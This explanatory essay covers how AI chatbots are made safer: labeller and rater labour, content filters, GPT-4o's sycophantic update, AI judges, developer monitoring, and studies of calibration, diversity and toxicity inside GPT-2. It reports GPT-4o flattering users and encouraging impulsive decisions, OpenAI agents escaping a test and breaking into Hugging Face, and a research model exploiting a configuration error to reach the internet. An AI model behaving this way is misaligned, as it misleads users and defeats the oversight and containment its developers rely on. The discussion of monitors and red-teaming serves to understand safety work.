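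The contracts ended eight months early. In February 2022 Sama had begun a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting violent and sexual images. It delivered a sample of 1,400, some of which fell into OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse, according to a billing document. Sama said that OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after work began, and that it cancelled all the work once its East African staff raised concerns. OpenAI called it a miscommunication, and said that it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. The workers remember their managers giving a different reason, a TIME article published on 14 February about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Both explanations may be true. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects without the bonus,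 and others lost their jobs.

Richard Mathenge, who had worked on the ChatGPT project, told TIME that "we were dealing with serious trauma". In 2023 he was one of 150 African workers who voted to found a content moderators' union. He and three former colleagues also petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate the outsourcing of such work. CBS News later heard similar accounts from Kenyans who had worked on projects for Meta and OpenAI. Sama left content moderation and language work in early 2023, and that year it invited Fairwork, a University of Oxford project that scores employers, to assess its working conditions. In a follow-up assessment, Fairwork (2025) still described insecure contracts, low wages and weak protection as common in data work generally.

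### What a filter changes

Developers can use a label such as "hate speech" to train a detector, to delete similar passages from later models' pretraining data, or to train the chatbot itself, for instance by giving it a low reward for writing similar text. In its statement to Perrigo, OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan labels contributed to the detector and to the cleaning of training data. It did not mention using them to train ChatGPT directly, although TIME's profile of Mathenge loosely describes the work that way.

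These uses affect a model differently. Cleaning the pretraining text can keep a future model from learning something, but it doesn't change a model that already exists. Training the chatbot on the labels changes its weights. A detector is a separate program that intercepts the chatbot's harmful replies, and the chatbot remains just as likely to write them.

Three months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI described a detector of this kind in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The detector classifies sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Much of the team's effort went into defining the categories, writing instructions for labellers and checking the quality of the data. Harmful text is rare in real traffic, and a random sample would contain little of it, so the team also used active learning, in which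 the current classifier helps pick the next examples for people to label.

That rarity also affects how a filter performs. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. The table compares a lightly tuned chatbot, for which 1% of replies are harmful, with a heavily tuned one, for which 0.01% are.

| | Lightly tuned | Heavily tuned |
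|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies written | 10,000 | 100 |
| Harmful replies that reach users | 500 | 5 |
| Harmless replies blocked | 4,950 | about 5,000 |
| Share of blocked replies that were harmless | 34% | 98% |

To a user counting harmful replies, the lightly tuned chatbot with its filter looks the same as an unfiltered one that writes harmful text in 0.05% of replies. The count cannot show whether the model has improved or the filter is blocking its harmful replies. The last row shows that once tuning has made harmful replies rare, nearly everything the filter stops is harmless, unless the developer makes the filter less sensitive and accepts that it will miss more of the harmful replies.

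Anyone who types prompts into a commercial chatbot is testing a whole system, so a refusal may come from the model or from a filter. A filter is even further from removal than tuning that only suppresses a behaviour, because it does not change the model. If the developer switches the filter off, the old behaviour returns at once, without retraining. The filter also protects only people who reach the model through the developer's service, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it.

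### A passage that the labels did not fit

In early March 2022, in the last weeks of the project, a Sama worker was reading an erotic story that begins with a rape, but in which the victim later starts to reciprocate. The worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment.

More detailed instructions could settle the label, for example by putting a passage in the category if any part of it describes a sexual assault. But somebody has to choose that rule, and the right choice depends on what the label is for. A filter for a public chatbot would probably block the passage as explicit whichever box the worker ticked. A detector meant to find depictions of assault should flag the passage because of its opening. If the label will be used to teach a chatbot what to write, the ending may be the worst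 part, because it presents rape as something the victim comes to want, and a "sexual violence" label doesn't record that problem.

Asking more people doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose 60% of reviewers would call the passage sexual violence and 40% would not. A detector trained with the usual logarithmic penalty does best, on average, by scoring the passage 0.6. More reviewers make that estimate more precise, but the developer still has to decide whether to block a passage with that score, and does so by setting a threshold.

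### Gemini's raters and their changing rules

Google's chatbot, Gemini, depends on similar work. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that thousands of people in the United States rate its output for GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by the Japanese company Hitachi. Tangermann summarizes the findings in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*. The raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, far more than the Kenyan labellers, but they too described tight deadlines and distressing material. Rachel Sawyer, a rater, said that nobody had warned her about such content and that the job description never mentioned moderation. Raters without medical training checked answers about chemotherapy.

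The Guardian also reported a change in the raters' rules on hate speech. Previously Gemini was not supposed to use racial slurs at all. Under guidelines from early 2025, it could repeat a slur that the user had typed but not introduce one itself. Such a rule might help a historian who pastes in a letter from the 1920s and asks for a translation. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans the use of its tools for hate speech but allows educational, documentary, scientific or artistic exceptions. When Google added the wording on exceptions in December 2024, it said that the update introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement. Rating these replies is difficult because the same slur in the same reply may be acceptable for one user and not for another, and raters often can't tell from the text alone who is asking or why.

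The new rule's effect on Gemini depends on how Google uses the ratings. Google told the Guardian that the ratings help it measure its systems "but do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, the change could make Gemini look safer without altering it. For example, if Gemini echoed users' slurs in 2% of the relevant conversations both before and after the change, the recorded rate of violations would fall from 2% to zero. If Google did train on the ratings, Gemini would echo slurs more often, because training would no longer penalise those replies.

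The raters' work may have been used for more than measurement. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that they also edited and rewrote Gemini's answers, and developers use this kind of example for supervised fine-tuning. Google's use of the word "directly" does not rule that out, but the reports do not prove it.

GlobalLogic's workforce was also unsettled. WIRED gave higher pay figures than the Guardian for raters with specialist backgrounds, known as super-raters. They started at $28 to $32 an hour, but the company later brought in new ones through other contractors at $18 to $22. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a union's legal complaint alleging that GlobalLogic had silenced workers who discussed their pay. That August, more than 200 raters lost their jobs without warning, according to Goreja's account in Business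 Standard of WIRED's reporting. High turnover harms the data as well as the workers, because a rule like the one about repeated slurs works only if raters apply it consistently from month to month.

### Contractors who write the harmful prompts

Some of this work has moved from reading harmful text to trying to elicit it from chatbots. In June 2026 WIRED revealed that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* reports that one round, finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. A spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts included hundreds about suicide and self-harm and hundreds more about eating disorders, many of them in the voice of a child in crisis.

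Meta called this testing a standard way of making chatbots safe for young people, and said it does not train its own models on the results. The three rivals had not agreed to the tests, which their terms of service forbid. Former contractors found the work alarming, and some feared they might be generating or storing abuse material. The results are limited as evidence about tuning because the contractors used ordinary accounts, so their spreadsheets recorded how each company's whole system, including any filters, responded to a prompt.

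In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue that red-teamers face psychological harms tied to playing a malicious user. Unlike a labeller, who reads what somebody else wrote, a red-teamer has to think up the harmful material and keep the conversation going. The researchers look for ways to protect red-teamers in the habits of actors, conflict photographers and mental health professionals, whose jobs also involve taking on or witnessing other people's distress.

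### Users as reviewers: the GPT-4o update

Companies also collect judgements from people they don't pay. ChatGPT users can give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those ratings helped make GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, markedly sycophantic in an update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

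OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on votes from users, who tend to like replies that agree with them. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

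A small example shows how modest a change can be enough. Let the total reward be

r = r(main) + w × r(users)

where w is the weight on users' votes. Say that a candid reply beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main signal and loses to it by 2 points on the votes. The candid reply is then ahead by 1 − 2w, so it wins when w is below 0.5 and loses when w is above it. In the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, with β = 0.1, raising w from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by about 55. The main signal is the same as before and still favours candour.

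OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, but none of the tests that governed releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, as one would expect if its fault was pleasing people too much. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

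The episode can't establish that GPT-4o had a suppressed tendency to flatter all along, although the phrase "holding in check" suggests it did. The new signal rewarded flattery, and it might have taught the habit just as quickly to a model that had never had it. The episode does show that a safeguard made of rewards lasts only as long as later training keeps rewarding the same thing.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and says this quickly reduced much of the harm. It began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. In the hours between, ChatGPT behaved noticeably differently even though its weights had not changed.

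### Models as judges

Human reviewers can be costly and inconsistent, and the work sometimes harms them, so an obvious alternative is to have a model do the judging. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* established this approach in 2022. People wrote a short list of principles, and a model used them to criticise and rewrite its own replies to harmful requests. The rewritten replies served as examples for supervised fine-tuning. For the preference stage, a model read a request, two possible replies and one of the principles, then chose the reply that better fitted the principle. The probabilities it gave the two choices replaced crowdworkers' votes as training data for the reward model. Anthropic still used human comparisons for helpfulness, but none for harmlessness.

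Methods like this are now routine. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on ideal replies "written by humans or existing models", and its reward signals measure, among other things, agreement with the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. WIRED reported that GlobalLogic raters alleged their work was helping to train an automated system that could replace them.

An AI judge spares people from reading the same kind of abuse thousands of times, and it can apply a rule more evenly than a tired worker with two minutes per passage. But like the Sama worker, it has to interpret a principle against depicting sexual violence when the scene changes halfway through. The worker stopped and asked, while the judging model will produce an interpretation every time, whether or not anybody at the company has thought about it. If the judge was tuned on human preferences, the new model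 may also inherit whatever the original reviewers missed.

### Layers around the model

By late 2026 OpenAI was treating tuning as one safeguard among several. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes a "defense in depth" that combines isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when employees use a model, and protections against misuse once it is public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that monitoring now covers most uses inside and outside the company. The incident was in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

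The monitors do more than the toxicity filter of 2022, which screened a model's replies. They also track how a model uses its tools, and if a research model reaches the internet, they alert security staff and pause the work automatically. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. In September, monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Other developers also use checks outside the model. Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, for example, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to find people who misuse its products.

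This makes commercial chatbots harder to use as evidence about tuning. OpenAI can switch off its own filters and directly compare a base model with its tuned version. Outsiders can do the same only where a developer has released the weights of both. For closed models such as GPT-4, they depend on the comparisons the developer chooses to publish.

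## GPT-4 before and after tuning: the same exam scores, with less calibration and less variety

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, its training data or most of its training method. But the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives some scores for both the base model and the tuned version, so outsiders can see part of what RLHF changed without access to the weights.

### The exams

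OpenAI gave both versions of GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections, ranging from law school admission to wine theory. The prompt included worked answers from a similar exam, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing an answer. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining.

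Scores on individual exams changed a good deal. The tuned model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15. It gained 13 points in chemistry and lost 13 in microeconomics, but the microeconomics exam has only 30 questions, so that loss amounts to four answers. The longest test, 1,080 practice questions for doctors, is more informative. The score on it fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, a gap that would arise by chance roughly one time in twelve if the two scores were independent. Scores on the three wine exams, also fairly long, rose slightly. Overall there is little sign of an alignment tax on this kind of test, although multiple-choice exams barely test the skills that suffered most in InstructGPT, such as translation. OpenAI left written answers out of the comparison because the way it collects them favours a model that follows instructions.

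On TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT, but RLHF then brought a large improvement. Since the exam scores had barely moved, tuning probably changed which answers the model gave more than it changed the model's knowledge. OpenAI did not check whether TruthfulQA questions were in the tuning data.

### What the safety figures compare

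The report's safety figures compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 rather than with GPT-4 before tuning. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and it produced toxic text on 0.73% of RealToxicityPrompts openings, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These differences combine the effects of a better base model and more safety training. The report gives no toxicity rate for GPT-4's base model.

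It does show replies from an "early" GPT-4 beside those from a later one. When asked how to make a bomb, the early version outlined some steps and the later one declined. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, the early version refused and the later one suggested discount shops and duty-free. The early version had evidently been tuned already, since it introduced itself as an AI model developed by OpenAI before refusing the cigarette question.

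To correct both kinds of mistake, OpenAI had GPT-4 itself grade replies against a written rubric. It classed each reply as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer. Training then rewarded refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. OpenAI acknowledged that "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's restrictions, could still draw out forbidden content. Judged by the test of indirect prompts, the tuned model therefore retained at least some of what tuning had hidden.

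### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

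ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose a base model answers 200 questions with two options each. On each of the 100 hard questions, it assigns its top option a probability of 60%, and it is right 60 times. On each of the 100 easy ones, it assigns its top option 90%, and it is right 90 times. Suppose tuning then raises every probability to the power 2.5 and rescales each pair to add up to one.

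| | Hard questions | Easy questions | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, before and after | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 | |
| Confidence before | 60% | 90% | 0 |
| Confidence after | 73% | 99.6% | 11.5 points |

The model's top choice is the same on every question, so it still gets 150 right and its exam score doesn't change. But a user relying on its confidence would see one error in ten, when its probabilities implied one in 250.

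GPT-4 also became less calibrated after tuning. OpenAI tested it on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and used the probability the model gave to each of the letters A to D as its confidence. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the match was significantly worse after tuning.

The training objectives may explain the drop in calibration. Suppose answer A is right in 60% of cases, answer B is right in the rest, and the model gives A probability p. Under the pretraining penalty, the average loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6, so the model does best when p matches how often A is right. If training instead gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. The KL penalty lowers the best value of p, to about 92% with β = 0.1 and a reference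 model at 60%.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests this reasoning on three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning, both trained with the pretraining kind of penalty, were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) instead finds that instruction tuning on examples did significant harm and that RLHF afterwards added little. The harm grew with longer training and with poorly distributed synthetic examples, so the two results may differ because the models were trained differently. In the Mistral work, reasoning at length before answering also hurt calibration, making even base models underconfident.

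There is fairly good evidence that the lost calibration can be recovered. Sampling at temperature T raises a model's token probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them, so T = 2.5 would exactly undo the sharpening in the example above. Anthropic happened to use the same value in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), on a model tuned with its helpfulness and harmlessness data. The model looked very miscalibrated at first, but this one setting largely corrected it on several separate tests. That could not have happened if tuning had destroyed the difference between sure and doubtful answers. This was a quick experiment, and the researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that temperature can't repair. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports improvements from temperature and from further fine-tuning, on open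 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still says that post-training harms calibration, though it relies on OpenAI's 2023 result for the central claim. It adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a blind guess is the better choice. It also says that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

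### Fewer different answers

A sharper distribution also makes a model repeat itself. The GPT-4 report has no measurements of this, so the evidence comes from open models.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by RLHF. They had each version write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's 16 summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's, although a third measure, based on whether the summaries contradicted one another, showed no real difference. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. But GPT-4, used to judge quality, preferred the RLHF model's summaries, both of Reddit posts and of news articles, which neither model had been trained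 to summarise.

The comparison starts from the supervised model, so it leaves out any variety lost before RLHF began. In models trained to follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. They also tried a stronger KL penalty, which should preserve variety according to the ideal formula. Quality fell, as expected, but variety also fell.

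*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) did include the base model, comparing Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions (Meta's own and three stages of Tülu 3). The simplest task was to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10. Over 1,500 picks, the tuned models chose 7 far too often, and Meta's version chose it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 more often than any other number, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

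When asked for ten random numbers at once, the tuned models spread their choices more evenly but avoided repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base models most often produced three repeats, while every tuned model most often produced none.

The researchers then had the models play two games in which predictability costs points. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and always countered its likeliest move. In rock paper scissors, a perfectly random player breaks even. In hide and seek, with the model hiding, a perfectly random player wins about 86% of rounds, a net score of 71.4. These are the net scores, wins minus losses in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter models:

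| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, finished | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a habit that people share.

Readers can see the sameness in poetry. Meta's tuned model wrote five four-line poems about coffee. Three open with "Rich aroma fills the air" and the other two open with a steaming cup. All five of its poems about sleep begin with "Softly". One of the base model's coffee poems opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine".

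Adjusting the temperature did not repair this loss of variety as it had repaired calibration. West and Potts raised the temperature for each tuned 8-billion-parameter model until the next token was at least as unpredictable as in the base model, but the numbers it generated were still less evenly distributed than the base model's. Much of the extra randomness went into outputs that were not valid numbers. In a multiple-choice test, a researcher can look at only the four answer letters. Free generation allows any output, so a higher temperature makes nonsense more likely as well as good answers that the model rarely gives.

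### Reviewers who like the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the loss to the people who judge the replies. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If reviewers give such text extra credit, the reward model learns to do the same. The researchers write the learned reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log reference(y | x) + ε(x)

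where r_true is how good the reply really is, the reference model's log-probability stands for how typical the text is, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. Put this reward into the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, and the typicality term becomes another power of the reference probability:

tuned(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α / β

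With no bias, γ is 1 and equally good replies keep their original proportions. With any positive bias, the likelier reply gains. Suppose a base model knows three equally good jokes about coffee:

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| γ = 2.5 | 72% | 20% | 7% |
| γ = 6.7 | 97% | 3% | 0.2% |

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical reply had the higher helpfulness rating. They got α = 0.57 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, another large base model. The last row of the table combines the estimate of 0.57 with β = 0.1. It should not be taken as a prediction, because they fitted α to average log-probability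 per token and to one rating scale.

The estimate shows a preference, but it is less certain that the preference is a bias. One of two equally correct replies can be clearer or better organised, and a base model may well assign that reply a higher probability. Some of α could therefore reflect a reasonable preference for good writing.

Typicality in comparisons also can't explain variety lost before any comparisons are used. On a poem-writing test with the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, where a higher score means that the poems differ more in meaning, the base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after DPO, so more than two thirds of the fall came before preference tuning. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, attributes part of the problem to the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. They found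 that these markers alone narrow what a tuned model writes, even at high temperature.

More recent measurements also show variety being lost over several stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks a base model as it is trained into an ordinary chat model and, separately, into a model that reasons step by step. On one measure of variety, the finished chat model scored below the base model on seven of eight tasks. For one set of news summaries, most of the drop came with DPO (1.09 for the base model, 0.99 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.77 after DPO). For story prompts, all of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning (1.16 to 1.02). The reasoning model kept more variety than the chat model and scored above the base model on three tasks.

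### Asking for several answers at once

In the typicality formula, the less likely jokes keep their order and their probabilities never reach zero, so they should be recoverable. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover them by changing only the prompt. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several answers with the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee. A model that usually gives the same joke when asked for one can still give a sensible answer when asked for a range of jokes.

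After DPO, Tülu 3 retained 23.8% of the base model's variety on the poem test when asked directly and 66.8% with verbalized sampling. When asked directly for a story opening with "Without a goodbye", a model continued with "Elara vanished" and her cold side of the bed in three examples in a row. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a disc jockey collapsing behind the turntables. When asked for the US states with probabilities, Claude Sonnet 4 gave figures close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus, while direct requests to name a state kept producing California and Texas.

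So a good part of the variety was suppressed rather than removed. The missing third may have been removed, or a better prompt might recover it. None of these studies measured how much retraining would bring it back.

The variety that returns may also differ from the variety that was lost. A model writing a list can make each item unlike the earlier ones, just as the tuned Llama models avoided repeating numbers, so five jokes in a list are not five independent draws. The stated probabilities may not matter much either. In human ratings from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes scored 1.83 with direct requests, 2.93 when the model simply listed several, and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. The gain over a plain list was larger for poems and stories.

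*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers to a question. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the valid answers and the original verbalized prompt covered 77.6%. Most of that gap came from where the instruction was placed. Moving the plain request from the user's message to the system prompt lowered its coverage to 76.3%, and moving the verbalized prompt from the system prompt to the user's message raised its coverage to 87.2%. Most of the variety seems to come from asking for many answers at once, which both methods do.

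### Whether anyone misses the variety

A person who asks for the capital of Australia wants the same answer every time, and even in creative writing people often prefer the conventional option. West and Potts held poetry contests on four topics, in which people compared poems by the base model and two tuned models. A base-model poem won every contest for originality and none for pleasantness. When people chose the poem they preferred, the base model's poems ranked lowest, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15. Across the contests, preference correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Tuning therefore helped if the aim is to write one poem that the next reader will like.

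But a reviewer who compares two replies doesn't see the many similar ones that other users receive, so they can't penalize the repetition. A reader may enjoy one story about Elara, but a teacher who has to mark thirty of them would notice how alike they are. Taste also varied more than the averages suggest, since a base-model poem won one of the four preference contests.

The lack of variety can also hurt developers, who often train models on text written by other models. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each of several methods, then trained three small models on the results. Without this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on mathematics tests. Training on questions from direct requests lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on questions from the best form of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%.

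Losing variety may sometimes be welcome in games. West and Potts point out that people use unpredictable strategies mostly in competitive and possibly deceptive settings, where a less capable model might be safer. This is a reason to choose how much variety to keep, but RLHF as commonly practised doesn't offer a good way to do so. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) describes an alternative that maximizes variety subject to a constraint on quality. The method's main version beat RLHF on both variety and quality in every setting tested on Qwen and Llama models.

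## Abusive language in GPT-2: a small model examined inside before and after tuning

Unlike GPT-4, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) is small and has public weights, so anyone can run it and record every number it computes. In 2024, researchers at Michigan, Harvard and Sydney tuned GPT-2 to write less abuse, then looked for what had changed inside it. Their work is easier to follow after seeing what another group found a year earlier by inspecting much simpler models, some of which did little more than count letters.

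### Letters, stories and the "wrapper"

A suppressed ability is hard to tell from a removed one in a large language model, partly because nobody has a full list of what the model can do. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) therefore built small models whose abilities they had chosen.

One model learned in pretraining to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. The letter was almost always a, and was b in only one example in a thousand. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. A model can get all of these right by counting the a's as before and adding one, without learning to count b.

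Fine-tuning seems to have left the model's ability to count a's in place. The fine-tuned model did badly when asked to count them, but when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 of its neurons (the small units that make up much of each layer), it could count a's again and got worse at counting b's. A probe could also read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations, so the network was still computing it. Jain and colleagues call the few added neurons a "wrapper", a small piece of new computation over an old ability that still works.

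The old ability survived best when fine-tuning used a low learning rate, so that each training step moved the weights only a little. At a hundredth of the pretraining rate, a probe recovered the count of a's about as well as it had before fine-tuning. At a tenth, it recovered the count less well when a shortcut like "add one" was available. Developers usually fine-tune at rates well below those of pretraining, so the result at the lower rate is relevant to real models, but it isn't guaranteed to apply to them.

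The researchers also worked with models that write short children's stories. These had learned in pretraining to include features such as a twist or a bad ending on request, and fine-tuning then taught them to leave out twists. The experiment has the control that most such work lacks, a model that had never seen a story with a twist. The clearest comparison is with two fine-tuned versions that wrote twists no more often than the control did at the start. This is how often each wrote one as the researchers trained it to do so again:

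| Training steps | Fine-tuned, version 1 | Fine-tuned, version 2 | Never saw twists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The control took about 300 steps to reach the level the fine-tuned models reached in 30. By this relearning test, fine-tuning had suppressed the twists rather than removed them. The samples were probably small, since nearly all the published percentages match counts out of 16 stories, but the training losses support the same conclusion. The fine-tuned models' losses fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

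### How a layer favours some words over others

The Michigan group used GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters and 24 layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of 1,024 numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds to these numbers, and their final values determine the probabilities for the next token.

Much of what a layer adds comes from a block of 4,096 neurons. Each neuron has two fixed vectors of 1,024 numbers, a key k and a value v. If x is the list that arrives at the block, the block's output is

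output = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

The dot product x · kᵢ is large when x resembles the neuron's key. The function σ passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and turns negative ones into negative numbers close to zero. The output is therefore a sum of the value vectors, each scaled by how strongly the current text triggers its neuron. Tuning can change that sum by altering the value vectors or how strongly the text triggers each neuron.

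A value vector makes some words more likely and others less likely. If we ignore the effect of later layers, adding mᵢvᵢ multiplies the weight of a word w by exp(mᵢ × e · vᵢ), where e is the vector that stands for w in the model's vocabulary. Suppose that e · vᵢ is 2 for a swear word and 0 for "cow". The neuron then multiplies the swear word's probability relative to "cow" by about 20 at a trigger strength of 1.5, but by only about 2.7 at a trigger strength of 0.5.

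Because the exponents add up, a thousand neurons that each lower the exponent by 0.002 have the same effect as that one neuron falling from 1.5 to 0.5. The disagreement over how DPO works in GPT-2 is largely about whether it more closely resembles the many small changes or the single large one.

### Finding the vectors behind the abuse

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, started with 561,808 online comments that people had labelled toxic or not. They trained a probe on GPT-2's activations for 90% of the comments, and it correctly classified 94% of the rest. The probe is a direction in the residual stream, so they could search the network for value vectors with similar directions, and they collected the 128 closest matches.

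The researchers listed the words that each vector promotes most. One vector promotes common swear words. Another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". Some promote sexual terms. Different vectors seem to correspond to different kinds of abuse in the web text GPT-2 learned from, and evidently no single vector controls all abusive output.

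Subtracting toxic vectors from GPT-2's last layer while it was writing made its output less toxic, so the vectors contribute to the abuse as well as lining up with the probe. The researchers tested this on the "challenge" part of RealToxicityPrompts, 1,199 openings chosen because they provoke extremely toxic text, and scored the results with Perspective API. GPT-2's average score fell from 0.453 to 0.305 when they subtracted the single value vector closest to the probe, and to 0.245 when they subtracted the probe's own direction.

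The challenge prompts are a stress test, and GPT-2's average toxicity score on them is close to 0.5. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, found that only 4.2% of GPT-2's outputs on RealToxicityPrompts scored 0.5 or higher.

### What DPO changed

Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of texts for DPO, starting from Wikipedia sentences. The better continuation in each pair was GPT-2's most likely output, and the worse one was GPT-2's output when the probe steered it towards toxic text. Training brought no further improvement after about 6,000 pairs. No person compared the continuations, so the only human judgement in the training came from the labelled comments used to train the probe. The experiment is therefore a better test of DPO than of human feedback. It is also slightly circular, because Lee and colleagues used the same probe to generate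 the worse continuations and to choose which vectors to track, though the challenge prompts and the Perspective scores are independent of it.

After DPO, the average toxicity score on the challenge prompts fell by more than half, to 0.208. One of the milder prompts is the single word "Holy". GPT-2's most likely next word was a swear word, and the rest of its continuation expressed gladness at having got this book. The tuned version wrote "cow, this is a great book!" The swear word had dropped to fourth among its most likely next words, behind "cow", "crap" and "Grail".

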